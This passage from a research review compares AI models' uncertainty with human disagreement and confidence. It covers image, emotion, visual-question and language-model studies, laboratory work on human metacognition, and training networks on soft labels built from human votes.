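On CIFAR-10H, the models split three times as often on photographs that divided people (22%) as on those where people agreed (7%). On FER+ the figures were 54% and 19%. Disagreement among the models was therefore a weak signal of human disagreement on both datasets. Singh and Pakrashi nevertheless describe the models' unanimity on CIFAR-10H as uninformative about ambiguity, because the models were unanimous on 78% of the photographs that divided people, compared with 93% of those where people agreed.

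The researchers suggest that the match is weak because hard labels give a network no information about which images divide people, and that it may be better on FER+ because its training labels came from majority votes. The second explanation is difficult to separate from another difference between the datasets. People disagree much more about faces, and the amount of disagreement varies widely from face to face. The ranking of CIFAR-10H photographs depends largely on whether one person in 51 happened to make a mistake, which no model could predict.

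### How a small number of votes hides a correlation

The fewer votes an item has, the more its measured disagreement depends on who happened to vote. If 90% of people would call a picture a cat and 10% would call it a dog, three voters will be unanimous 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). The picture then gets an entropy of zero, the same as a picture that nobody would dispute.

If half the pictures in a collection had this 90/10 split and everyone agreed about the other half, a model that separated the two groups perfectly would still have a correlation of only 0.40 with the entropy measured from three votes per picture. The correlation would be 0.50 with five votes and 0.92 with fifty.

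Statisticians call this effect attenuation and describe it with a formula:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_people × R_model)

R is the reliability of a measure, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items rather than chance. It equals the square of the correlation between the measured and true scores. In the example, the reliability of the votes is therefore 0.40² = 0.16 with three votes, 0.25 with five and 0.85 with fifty. Suppose a model's true correlation with human disagreement is 0.5 and its own scores are perfectly reliable. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.20 with three votes, 0.25 with five and 0.46 with fifty. If the model's scores also varied by chance, for instance between training runs, and had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation with three votes would fall to 0.18.

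The three votes per image in CIFAR-10N therefore partly explain why its correlation is low, but not why it is as low as 0.005. If human and model uncertainty matched as well as on CIFAR-10H, and the votes were as unreliable as in the example, the correlation would be about 0.09. Mendes and colleagues tested on a fifth of the 50,000 images, and those 10,000 are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.09 clearly from zero. Careless labelling would lower the correlation further, but nearly all the disagreement between labellers would have to be random for it to fall to 0.005. Someone should check how the votes were matched to the images before treating this result as evidence about people and networks.

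### Captions, photographs and confident disagreement

Riedler and colleagues had only five human votes per item, but they also had each person's confidence. They tested 13 vision-language models from five families. Each model judged whether a statement was true, false or undecided, first from a caption and then from the photograph. The researchers correlated each model's predictive entropy with the entropy of the five votes and with people's average lack of confidence.

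The median Spearman correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. With 225 items, a correlation has to exceed about 0.13 to be significant, which 88% of the caption correlations and 54% of the photograph correlations did. If five votes were as unreliable here as in the example above, a true correlation of 0.47 would show up as 0.235. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.47, because the captions in this study varied more in how much they divided people, which makes the votes more reliable.

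Riedler and colleagues removed one annotator at a time to check how much their results depended on single votes. The average entropy for captions fell only from 0.47 to 0.43. This suggests that the average level of disagreement doesn't depend much on any one annotator, but it doesn't show that five votes are enough to rank individual items reliably.

The match may be weaker on photographs partly because the models read them poorly. The best model agreed with the human majority on 91% of the captions, but no model did so on more than 62% of the photographs. The models often missed contradictions between a photograph and the statement, and a model that overlooks the relevant part of a photograph cannot be uncertain about that part.

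The other obstacle is that people who disagree are often confident in their answers. One photograph and its caption showed a dog playing with a football, and annotators twice judged the statement that the dog is happy. Two accepted it both times, reasoning that a playing dog is most likely happy. The other three answered "undecided" both times, because it is hard to say whether a dog is happy. They disagreed about how much to infer from the scene. Each annotator had high confidence, and a model that consistently applied either standard would similarly have low entropy.

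The models also varied widely in how unsure they were overall. On captions, normalised predictive entropy averaged 0.01 for one 27-billion-parameter model and 0.51 for a much smaller one. Both were given the same statements, so these levels depend more on how each model was built and trained than on the captions.

### Visual questions with free answers

Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, compared whole distributions instead of correlating entropies. They used VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each question was answered by ten people, who marked "yes", "maybe" or "no" to show whether they were confident in their answer. The researchers scored these marks as 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and dropped the questions that all ten people had answered identically. They then compared the human distribution with those of two models, the older LXMERT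 and the stronger BEiT3.

BEiT3 was much more accurate than LXMERT (84% compared with 67%), but its distribution was hardly closer to the human one, with a total variation distance of 0.436 compared with 0.448. To the researchers' surprise, both models came closest to people on the questions where people were least confident. For BEiT3, the distance was 0.416 on those questions and 0.455 on the ones where people were most confident.

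This surprise may come from how Lan and colleagues built the human distribution. They weighted each answer by the average confidence of the people who chose it, regardless of how many did. If eight people confidently answer "green", one "yellow" and one "blue", each colour gets a third of the weight. A model that reproduced the actual votes, 80%, 10% and 10%, would then have a distance of 0.47 from the human distribution. The problem is worst when everyone is confident, because every answer then gets the same weight. Both models seemed to do worst in these cases. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how far the models are from the votes.

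Lan and colleagues calibrated each model by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For BEiT3 this was 0.6, which made the model more confident and reduced its ECE from 0.094 to 0.039. But its distance from the human distribution rose from 0.436 to 0.488. Under the usual accuracy score for this dataset, an answer counts as fully correct if at least three of the ten people gave it, even if the other seven did not. Calibrating against this score raises confidence on questions people disagree about, much as calibrating against a majority vote does.

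Choosing a temperature to match the human distribution instead reduced the distance to 0.340 for BEiT3 and 0.354 for LXMERT. That temperature was 2.0 for both models, which flattens every prediction. The human distribution was flatter than the actual vote shares, so some of this improvement would probably disappear if the vote shares were the target.

### Language models answering questions

The broadest comparison for language models is by Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were the same models after further training to follow instructions. They computed several measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy over the answer letters, from each model's next-word probabilities.

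Model uncertainty matched human uncertainty most clearly on 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions answered by older adults. The correlations were weak to moderate, and on nearly every measure the instruction-trained models correlated less with people than their base models did. Larger models did not consistently match people better. On reading-comprehension questions, the correlation was significant only for some models and measures.

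The match was also very weak on a large set of survey questions modelled on the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something that might protect you from the sun on a beach. Each question had about 89 respondents, so a shortage of votes can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that the answers record what comes to mind first. One person may say "umbrella" and another "sunscreen" without either doubting that both would work.

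Moore and colleagues also used response time to measure how unsure individuals were, reasoning that people take longer over answers they doubt. Response time correlated less consistently with the models' uncertainty than the votes did. When people and models had to produce the answers to the general-knowledge questions themselves, human and model uncertainty had almost no significant correlation with each other.

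Two earlier studies had more encouraging results. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy over the most likely next words tended to match the uncertainty of human groups, though some of the strongest measures became less human-like in larger models. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) identified nine measures with especially strong correlations. The later comparison covers more models and larger, more varied datasets, and suggests that such results depend heavily on the type of question.

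The 30-model study also fitted a linear regression for each layer to predict the entropy of the human votes from the model's internal activations, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting. For one nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation reached about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for the measures based on its output. So the model's activations contain information about which questions divide people that its output probabilities do not show. But the regression was fitted to human votes and the output measures were not, so it may have learned which topics older adults find hard, which could be unrelated to how unsure the model is.

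### Current models and judgements of emotion

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four language models, including the more recent GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked each model which of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral") applied to 2,000 Reddit comments, and repeated each request 40 times to obtain a distribution. The Spearman correlation between the entropy of the models' answers and the entropy of the human labels was between 0.20 and 0.24. A much smaller model, trained on labelled comments from the same collection, reached 0.47.

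Each comment had only three to five annotators, which must have lowered all these figures. However, comments with complete agreement or complete disagreement made up half the sample, compared with about a fifth of the full collection, and an excess of extreme cases usually raises a correlation.

The models' entropy may partly reflect how many emotions they listed rather than how uncertain they were. The prompt told them to select every emotion that applied, so a model that listed joy and love in all 40 responses would have an entropy of 1 bit even though its answer never varied. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was about the same at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same response every time (0.216), as at a temperature of 1, where its responses vary (0.209). Much of the apparent match may therefore come from comments that express several emotions at once.

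A model can also come close to the human distributions for the wrong reason. Of the four general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average divergence from those distributions, but its entropy correlation was about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's (0.235 and 0.228). Inoshita and colleagues attribute the smaller divergence to the model choosing "neutral" more often than people did, which avoided large errors.

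### Reasoning and the prediction of disagreement

Researchers can also ask a language model directly how many people would disagree. This tests how well the model predicts people's judgements rather than its own uncertainty. It may assign a high probability to a comment being hateful and still predict correctly that 40% of readers would say it isn't.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models from the same series with ordinary chat models that share their base models. Each model estimated the share of annotators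 who would answer yes to questions about hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply.

For items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. When the prompt contained no examples, their average error in the predicted share was 22 to 26 percentage points across the five datasets, compared with 19 to 24 for chat models told to reason step by step. Chat models that answered immediately had errors of 22 to 29 points and did worse than the reasoning models on four of the five datasets.

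So reasoning before answering does not seem to be the problem, and the harm from this kind of training looks modest. On randomly chosen items, where most people agree, the results were mixed. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement varied little by type of model but much more by task, from about 0.1 for ambiguous emotions to nearly 0.4 for hate speech. Having the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped.

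Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 concentrated on the written guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds. This fits the researchers' explanation that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one. The evidence is indirect, though, because the four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, not through the rewards themselves.

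### Likelihood judgements by frontier models

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested eight reasoning models, including Gemini-3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 105 items at random from COPA, an existing test of common-sense reasoning, and split each into two pairs of statements. In each of the 210 pairs, the first statement makes the second more or less likely. In one pair, the first statement is that there was an accident on the highway, and the second is that traffic was worse than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of the second statement from 0 to 100. Each model rated every pair 30 times.

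People and models largely agreed about statements that were very likely or very unlikely. For statements in between, the models rarely used the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 used it more than the others. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. On each of the 210 pairs, Gemini-3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human ratings.

To test how well one group's ratings predict another's, Kamath and colleagues had 30 new participants rate 30 of the pairs. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, and the new participants used the middle of the scale much as the first group had. The models' avoidance of the middle is therefore a real difference from people, not a result of who took part.

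The narrower spread is weaker evidence because thirty people differ in experience and temperament, whereas 30 runs of one model are like one person answering the same question 30 times. Nobody measured how much one person's ratings would vary. Spread is also different from doubt. An answer of "50" means the statement could easily go either way, so a model that answers "50" every time expresses doubt even though its answers have no spread.

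In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same number every time and showed no reasoning, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It is the newest large model in any of these comparisons, and none of them covers the strongest models released later in 2026.

### What a correlation leaves out

A model's uncertainty can correlate perfectly with human disagreement even when the model is far too sure or favours the wrong answer. Suppose four pictures of cats and dogs have the following votes.

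| Votes for "cat" | Entropy of the votes (bits) | Model A: "cat" | Model B: "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 99% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 97% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.97 | 95% | 40% |

Both models rank the pictures by uncertainty in the same order as the votes, so both have a Spearman correlation of 1. Model A is far too confident, so a system that refers pictures to a person when confidence is below 90% would refer none. Model B has the right entropy for every picture but gives the wrong animal the highest probability each time. Ni and colleagues use similar examples to argue for reporting the distance between distributions alongside the correlation.

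It is also hard to tell from a correlation how many disputed items a system would catch. Suppose, roughly, that human and model uncertainty follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and that the system refers the fifth of items on which the model is least sure. With a correlation of 0.22, it would refer about 32% of the most disputed tenth of items, compared with 20% if it chose items at random. The share would be about 40% with a correlation of 0.35 and 57% with one of 0.57. At the correlations found for photographs, the system would therefore do better than random selection but still miss most of the photographs that divide people.

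These figures depend on the items as well as the model. The same eight network designs had clearly higher correlations on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H, where most pictures are easy and there is little real disagreement to predict. The correlation on one dataset is a poor predictor of the correlation on another with a different mix of clear and disputed cases.

A model's uncertainty can still help predict its errors when it only weakly matches people's uncertainty. On the 2,571 FER+ faces that people disagreed about, the majority answer of Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks was wrong 9% of the time when the networks all agreed and 36% of the time when they split. A system that referred faces whenever the networks disagreed would catch 497 of the 600 errors on these faces, but it would not refer 1,195 of the faces, even though people disagreed about them.

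## Laboratory studies of how well human confidence tracks accuracy

A model's failure to match people's uncertainty is a fault only if that uncertainty predicts well when people are wrong. Psychologists usually test this by showing someone a picture too briefly, or with too much noise, for them to identify it with certainty. The person chooses an answer and then rates their confidence.

In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024), 60 people viewed handwritten digits from 1 to 8 for 300 milliseconds each, through light or heavy visual noise. They named each digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each person saw 480 pictures twice and, on average, gave two different answers to 36% of them. One person's answer is therefore a noisy sample, and some apparent disagreement between people would occur even if the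 same person answered repeatedly. Annotators who can study a photograph for as long as they like presumably change their answers less often.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Ratings like these show *metacognitive sensitivity*, which Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) define in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* as how well confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect responses. They don't show directly whether people are calibrated, because a rating of 3 out of 4 doesn't stand for any particular probability.

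Suppose a person answers 100 questions as follows.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 5 |
| Low confidence | 15 | 20 |

The chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half, is 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 would mean that it separated them perfectly.

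If this person says "high" means 99% and "low" means 90%, they are overconfident, since only 92% of the high-confidence answers and 43% of the low-confidence ones are right. But a researcher who knows the outcomes can replace the two figures with 92% and 43%, which makes the person's confidence calibrated and leaves its sensitivity at 0.80. No such correction works when confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so poor sensitivity is a more serious objection to copying people than poor calibration.

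Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, analysed the ratings from the digit experiment.

| Average rating (1 to 4) | Easy digits | Difficult digits |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Right answers | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| Wrong answers | 2.68 | 2.74 |

People were more confident when they were right, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.98 for easy digits to 0.65 for difficult ones. Confidence was therefore less informative where errors were more common.

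### Confidence and difficulty

The averages in the table imply that people identified roughly 80% of the easy digits and 60% of the difficult ones. If a rating of 1 means a pure guess among eight digits (12.5%), a rating of 4 means certainty, and the steps between them are equal, the average ratings correspond to about 85% confidence for the easy digits and 75% for the difficult ones. On this reading, people were overconfident by about 5 percentage points on easy digits and 15 on difficult ones. The gap was larger for difficult digits because confidence fell less than accuracy. Another reading of the scale would give different gaps, so ratings that aren't stated as probabilities are weak evidence about overconfidence.

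Clutter also seems to make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* (2006), observers judged the tilt of a target. They gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 60% of their wrong answers when the target was alone, but to only 30% when there were 16 items on the screen. Only four people took part in this test, but other work points the same way. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) says that Lau, Rahnev and others found that people are overconfident about things at the edge of vision or outside their attention.

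### People compared with an ideal observer

According to the leading theory, a person's confidence reflects their estimate of the probability that they are right. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, call this the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. If it were correct, confidence would use everything the person had seen, and there would be a strong case for copying human confidence in AI.

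Adler and Ma tested the hypothesis on 11 people, who saw a tilted shape for a twentieth of a second and decided which of two categories it came from. In one task, both categories were centred on the horizontal, and the tilts had a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the wide one. The researchers also varied how clearly people could see the tilt.

An ideal observer has to account for this clarity. Suppose a person perceives a tilt of 8°. If perception is perfect, the probability that the shape came from the wide category is 88%. If the person's perception is typically off by 10°, the narrow category becomes slightly more likely, at 56%, because a nearly horizontal shape could easily appear to be tilted by 8°.

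People adjusted for the clarity of the image, and a model that ignored clarity fitted their responses poorly. Simpler rules than the Bayesian model, in which people compare the perceived tilt with cut-offs that shift as the image gets less clear, fitted better than it did. The better of two such rules beat the Bayesian model by 1,398 units of log-likelihood. Adler and Ma count a difference above 5 as very strong evidence.

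That advantage is spread over 4,320 test responses per person, so the simple rule assigned only about 3% more probability to a typical response than the Bayesian model did. People clearly depart from the ideal calculation, but their behaviour in this task is close to it. The result is also weak evidence about calibration, because the Bayesian model allowed for each person having their own boundaries between ratings.

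The way people respond might also matter. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that confidence looked more Bayesian when people chose first and rated their confidence separately. Adler and Ma's main experiment used one button press for both, but a simple rule still fit best when they repeated it with separate presses.

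Later results are mixed. *Modality independent or modality specific?* (2023) tested judgements of sights and sounds, and reports that other rules fit every participant's data better than the Bayesian models did. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* (2021) reports that people's confidence rose with the probability calculated by a Bayesian model, but simple rules that approximate the calculation would produce a similar rise.

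### Extra weight on evidence for the chosen answer

The best-known departure from ideal confidence is the positive evidence bias. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw two overlaid striped patterns and judged which had the higher contrast. When the experimenters raised the contrast of both patterns without making the choice easier, people became more confident but no more accurate. A common explanation is that people weigh both patterns when they choose but mostly ignore the evidence against their choice when they rate their confidence.

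Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, found the same bias in neural networks. They trained networks to classify digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each one a second output that predicted whether its answer was correct. When they raised the contrast and noise in the test images so that accuracy stayed the same, the networks' confidence increased.

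The size and direction of the bias depended on the training images. When these varied in both contrast and noise, confidence on the digits increased by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only contrast varied, it increased by 0.27, because contrast then strongly predicted whether the network would be right. The bias reversed when only noise varied, and disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was fixed.

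For each set of test conditions, the networks trained on those conditions had confidence that best distinguished correct from incorrect answers. The bias may therefore be sensible in ordinary conditions but unhelpful in an unusual test. If high-contrast objects are usually easier to recognise, it makes sense to be more confident about them. The experiment shows that some training images produce the bias, but Webb and colleagues chose the ranges of contrast and noise in those images, and everyday vision may not resemble them.

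If the explanation is right, human confidence should be most useful on pictures like those people are used to. It would be a worse training target for images from a camera that brightens dark scenes and amplifies the noise too. People would probably be too confident about those images, and a model trained to copy them would learn to be overconfident as well.

Kozyra and colleagues offer another rational explanation, which is that people consider more possibilities than the experimenter offers. They calculate confidence with the softmax function, as most classifiers do. Let c be the probability of the chosen answer and pᵢ the probability of a rival. A small increase in the evidence for the chosen answer raises confidence in proportion to c(1 − c), while the same increase for the rival lowers it in proportion to c × pᵢ. The ratio of the two effects is

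(1 − c) / pᵢ

If a person considers only "cat" at 60% and "dog" at 40%, the ratio is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so evidence for "cat" and evidence for "dog" count equally. If they also consider foxes and other animals, "dog" might have only 20%. The ratio is then 0.4/0.2 = 2, so evidence for "cat" counts twice as much as evidence for "dog", even though the person is not ignoring anything.

Kozyra and colleagues trained networks on between two and ten digits and found that the bias grew with the number of digits. They did not test people. In their simulations, considering extra possibilities also made confidence less sensitive without reducing accuracy. So even if the bias is rational, it can make confidence a worse guide to whether someone has answered the experimenter's question correctly.

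Shekhar and Rahnev argue that neither neglected evidence nor a mistaken view of the task is needed to explain the effect. They trained 25 copies of each of three network designs to judge the orientation of striped patterns, and took each network's ordinary output as its confidence. With accuracy held at about 70%, confidence rose when they made the patterns stronger while also making them either more variable or more evenly matched with a competing pattern. The effect remained after temperature scaling. Inside the networks, the evidence for the two answers moved further apart on average and also became more variable.

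A calculation shows why this raises confidence. Suppose the evidence for the correct answer averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and negative values lead to the wrong answer, so accuracy is 69%. If the average and standard deviation both double, accuracy stays the same. But if a person or network reports high confidence whenever the evidence is above 3 or below −3, the share of high-confidence answers rises from 18% to 51%.

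The networks show that several mechanisms can produce the same bias, but not which of them people use. Adler and Ma's data count against the simplest version of neglected evidence, in which confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen option. In their task, extreme tilts were rare even in the wide category, so the evidence for that category alone weakened as the tilt increased. But people who chose the wide category became more confident, as they should have, because the evidence for the narrow category weakened even more.

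The rational explanations have limits too. Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, tested four models of a rational observer who sees only noisy evidence. Two reproduced the positive evidence bias that people show when choosing between stimuli. But when people had to say whether a bright stimulus was present at all, an unusually dark stimulus elsewhere made them more confident that it was, which none of the four models could explain.

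### Networks that imitate human decisions

Rafiei and colleagues built RTNet, a network that processes the same image repeatedly with randomly varying connection strengths. It adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold. The team trained it on correct digit labels, not on people's ratings, then adjusted the noise and thresholds to match average human accuracy.

Like people, RTNet was more confident when it was right, and its confidence predicted individual people's ratings of particular images. The correlation between its confidence and theirs was 64.8% as high as the average correlation between one person and the other 59. For three other networks, the figure was 41% to 54%. But much of RTNet's success may come from predicting that people are less confident about noisier images. When Rafiei and colleagues analysed each combination of difficulty and time pressure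 separately, RTNet predicted confidence no better than two of the other networks.

Shekhar and colleagues used RTNet to compare seven possible rules for human confidence. The rule based on the difference in raw evidence between the two leading digits fitted people's ratings best. Confidence based only on evidence for the chosen digit fitted much worse, as did the usual softmax confidence. The comparison depends on RTNet being a good model of human vision, which it was not in every respect. RTNet changed its answer on only 20% of repeated images, and under every rule it was more confident when the task stressed accuracy over speed, whereas people were not.

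If people do use the gap between the top two answers, they pay too little attention to the rest. Suppose a picture is twice as likely to show a cat as a dog, and nothing else is plausible, so the probability of "cat" is 67%. If a fox is as plausible as a dog, that probability falls to 50%, but the gap in raw evidence between "cat" and "dog" stays the same, so the person would be equally confident. Shekhar and colleagues therefore suggest using the gap to model people, but keeping softmax or entropy to assess how well a network is performing.

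### Differences between people

An average can hide people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *The Confidence Database*, Rahnev, Desender and colleagues (2020) combined 145 datasets with 8,787 participants and almost 4 million trials. They could check the link between confidence and accuracy for 4,768 people, and for 293 of them (6.1%), higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

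About a third of the 293 participants answered fewer than 50 questions, had an accuracy below 55%, or gave the same rating more than 95% of the time. None of these obvious explanations applies to the other 197, though chance must account for some of them. A team that wants to train a model on individual confidence should therefore check each annotator on items with known answers.

The database also casts doubt on using response time as a substitute for confidence, which Moore and colleagues did when comparing people with language models. People answered faster when they were more confident, but the average correlation was only −0.24 and varied widely between individuals.

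People also use rating scales differently. One person might give a 4 whenever they feel at least 75% sure, while another saves it for near certainty. Averaging their ratings would mix differences in how sure they are with differences in how they use the scale. Shekhar and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the boundaries between ratings separately for each person, which requires many answers per person. Some people hardly vary their ratings. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026), which reanalyses four large datasets, left out people whose ratings varied by less than one step of the scale, leaving 1,447 of 1,647 participants.

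### Ways of asking for doubt

How researchers ask about doubt affects the answers. The table shows how one person might describe the blurred animal in five formats.

| Question | Possible answer | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one label | Cat | Hides the person's doubt |
| Choose one and rate confidence | Cat, 3 out of 4 | People use the scale differently |
| Give probabilities | 70% cat, 30% dog | The numbers may be poorly calibrated |
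| Select every label that applies | Cat, dog | People may stop at the first plausible label |
| Answer yes, no or unsure for each label | Yes to cat, unsure about dog, no to the rest | Someone has to decide what "unsure" is worth |

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* uses a yes-or-no question about each option to relabel handwritten digits, citing survey research that found people consider each option more carefully in this format. It also cites evidence that people show little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when giving a numerical range. The weakness of numerical answers may therefore depend on which number people have to give.

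Asking about every label takes more work because each image needs ten answers instead of one. The answers must also be converted into probabilities. If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", the answer in the table becomes 50% cat and 50% dog. If it counts half as much, the result is 67% cat and 33% dog. The researchers calculated both versions, but the person's answer doesn't show which is closer to what they believed.

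Researchers can also present two decisions and ask which one the person is more confident about. This avoids differences in how people use a scale, but it ranks the decisions without giving probabilities. Asking about confidence can also affect how people perform the task. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019) traced such an effect, in experiments with reasoning puzzles, to the repeated appearance of the word "confident".

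Researchers could also pay people according to a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. Adler and Ma avoided this because it would have trained people to use a particular model of confidence, and they wanted to study how confidence works naturally. A team collecting labels to train a classifier, however, would benefit from teaching annotators to give better probabilities.

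## Training experiments that use the spread of human votes

The most direct way to teach a network people's doubt is to train it on soft labels made from their votes. Training adjusts the network's logits to lower the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target and q is the output. With a softmax output, a small increase in the logit of label i changes the cross-entropy at the rate

qᵢ − pᵢ

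Training therefore lowers the logit of any label whose probability is above its target and raises the logit of any label below it.

Suppose a network gives the blurred animal a 98% probability of being a cat. With the hard label "cat", the rate is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so training pushes the logit for "cat" slightly higher. It would do the same at 99.9%, because a softmax output never reaches 100%. With the 60/40 soft label, the rate is 0.98 − 0.60 = +0.38, so training pulls the logit down until the output reaches 60%. The gap between the two logits is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, compared with 3.9 at 98%.

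The minimum is the vote distribution for any number of labels. Singh and colleagues show this by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln (pᵢ/qᵢ)

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the entropy of the votes, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes p and the model's output q. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, the divergence is at least Σ pᵢ (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0, and it equals zero only when q matches p exactly. For the cat picture, the votes have an entropy of 0.67 in natural-log units, and the 98% output adds a divergence of 0.90.

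Training on one randomly chosen vote at a time has the same minimum as training on soft labels. If the target is "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, the average penalty equals the cross-entropy for a 60/40 soft label. With either method, the network learns the spread of votes in the dataset, which may contain too few votes to represent the wider population.

### The first experiments with CIFAR-10H

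Peterson and colleagues had human votes only for the 10,000 standard test images of CIFAR-10, so they trained on 9,000 of those images at a time and tested on the 50,000 standard training images. They trained eight network designs on the votes and again on single correct labels. They also tested the networks on photographs increasingly unlike the training images. In the most distant set, ImageNet-Far, zebras counted as horses and gazelles as deer.

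| Test photographs | Measure | Single labels | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Far | Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

These cross-entropies use the correct label as the target, so they test more than how well a network imitates people. A model that gave each of the ten categories 10% would score ln 10 = 2.3. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on single labels did worse than that, and the networks trained on votes did better. Some of the improvement may come from lower confidence alone, which temperature scaling could also provide, but temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy. The networks trained on votes were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which is what a system needs if it refers uncertain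 cases to a person.

The networks in this test had few training images, which left room for improvement. In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on all 50,000 standard images, then trained them further on the other images with several kinds of labels. They report that using human labels did not reduce accuracy. The table shows the cross-entropies (lower is better) for one design, DenseNet.

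| Labels in the second stage | Scored against human votes | Scored against correct labels | Correct labels, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average votes for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Votes for each picture | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One random vote at a time | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Mixup blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. The category average gives every picture of a cat the same soft label, however clear or blurred it is.

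The lowest possible cross-entropy against the votes is about 0.17, the average entropy of the votes themselves. DenseNet's excess over that minimum fell from 0.42 when it was trained on correct labels to 0.15 when it was trained on the votes for each picture. On the new photographs, though, most of the benefit did not depend on knowing which pictures people found hard. Votes for each picture lowered the cross-entropy by 0.11, category averages by 0.09 and mixup by 0.08. For another design, PyramidNet, category averages did better on the new photographs than votes for each picture (0.32 compared with 0.35).

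On familiar photographs, training on the votes made DenseNet's probabilities slightly worse at predicting the correct label (0.17 compared with 0.14). Most of the other designs also did slightly worse. The CIFAR-10H annotators were about 95% accurate on average, so training on their votes can add unnecessary uncertainty to an accurate network's predictions.

Peterson and colleagues also tested resistance to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a picture to cause an error. After a simple one-step attack, accuracy averaged 21% for networks trained on correct labels and 25% for those trained on votes. Training on votes cut the cross-entropy by about half, but for six of the eight designs it was still above 2.3, the value for a uniform guess. A stronger attack that repeats the step many times reduced accuracy to 0% with correct labels and 1% with votes. Training on votes made the networks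 less confident in the errors the attacks caused, but did little to prevent them.

### Soft labels from individual annotators

Votes don't show how sure each voter was, so Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked people for probabilities instead in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022). Their 248 participants gave the most likely label and its probability, a second label and probability if they wished, and any labels that definitely did not apply. The team collected about six answers for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, most chosen because people had disagreed about them.

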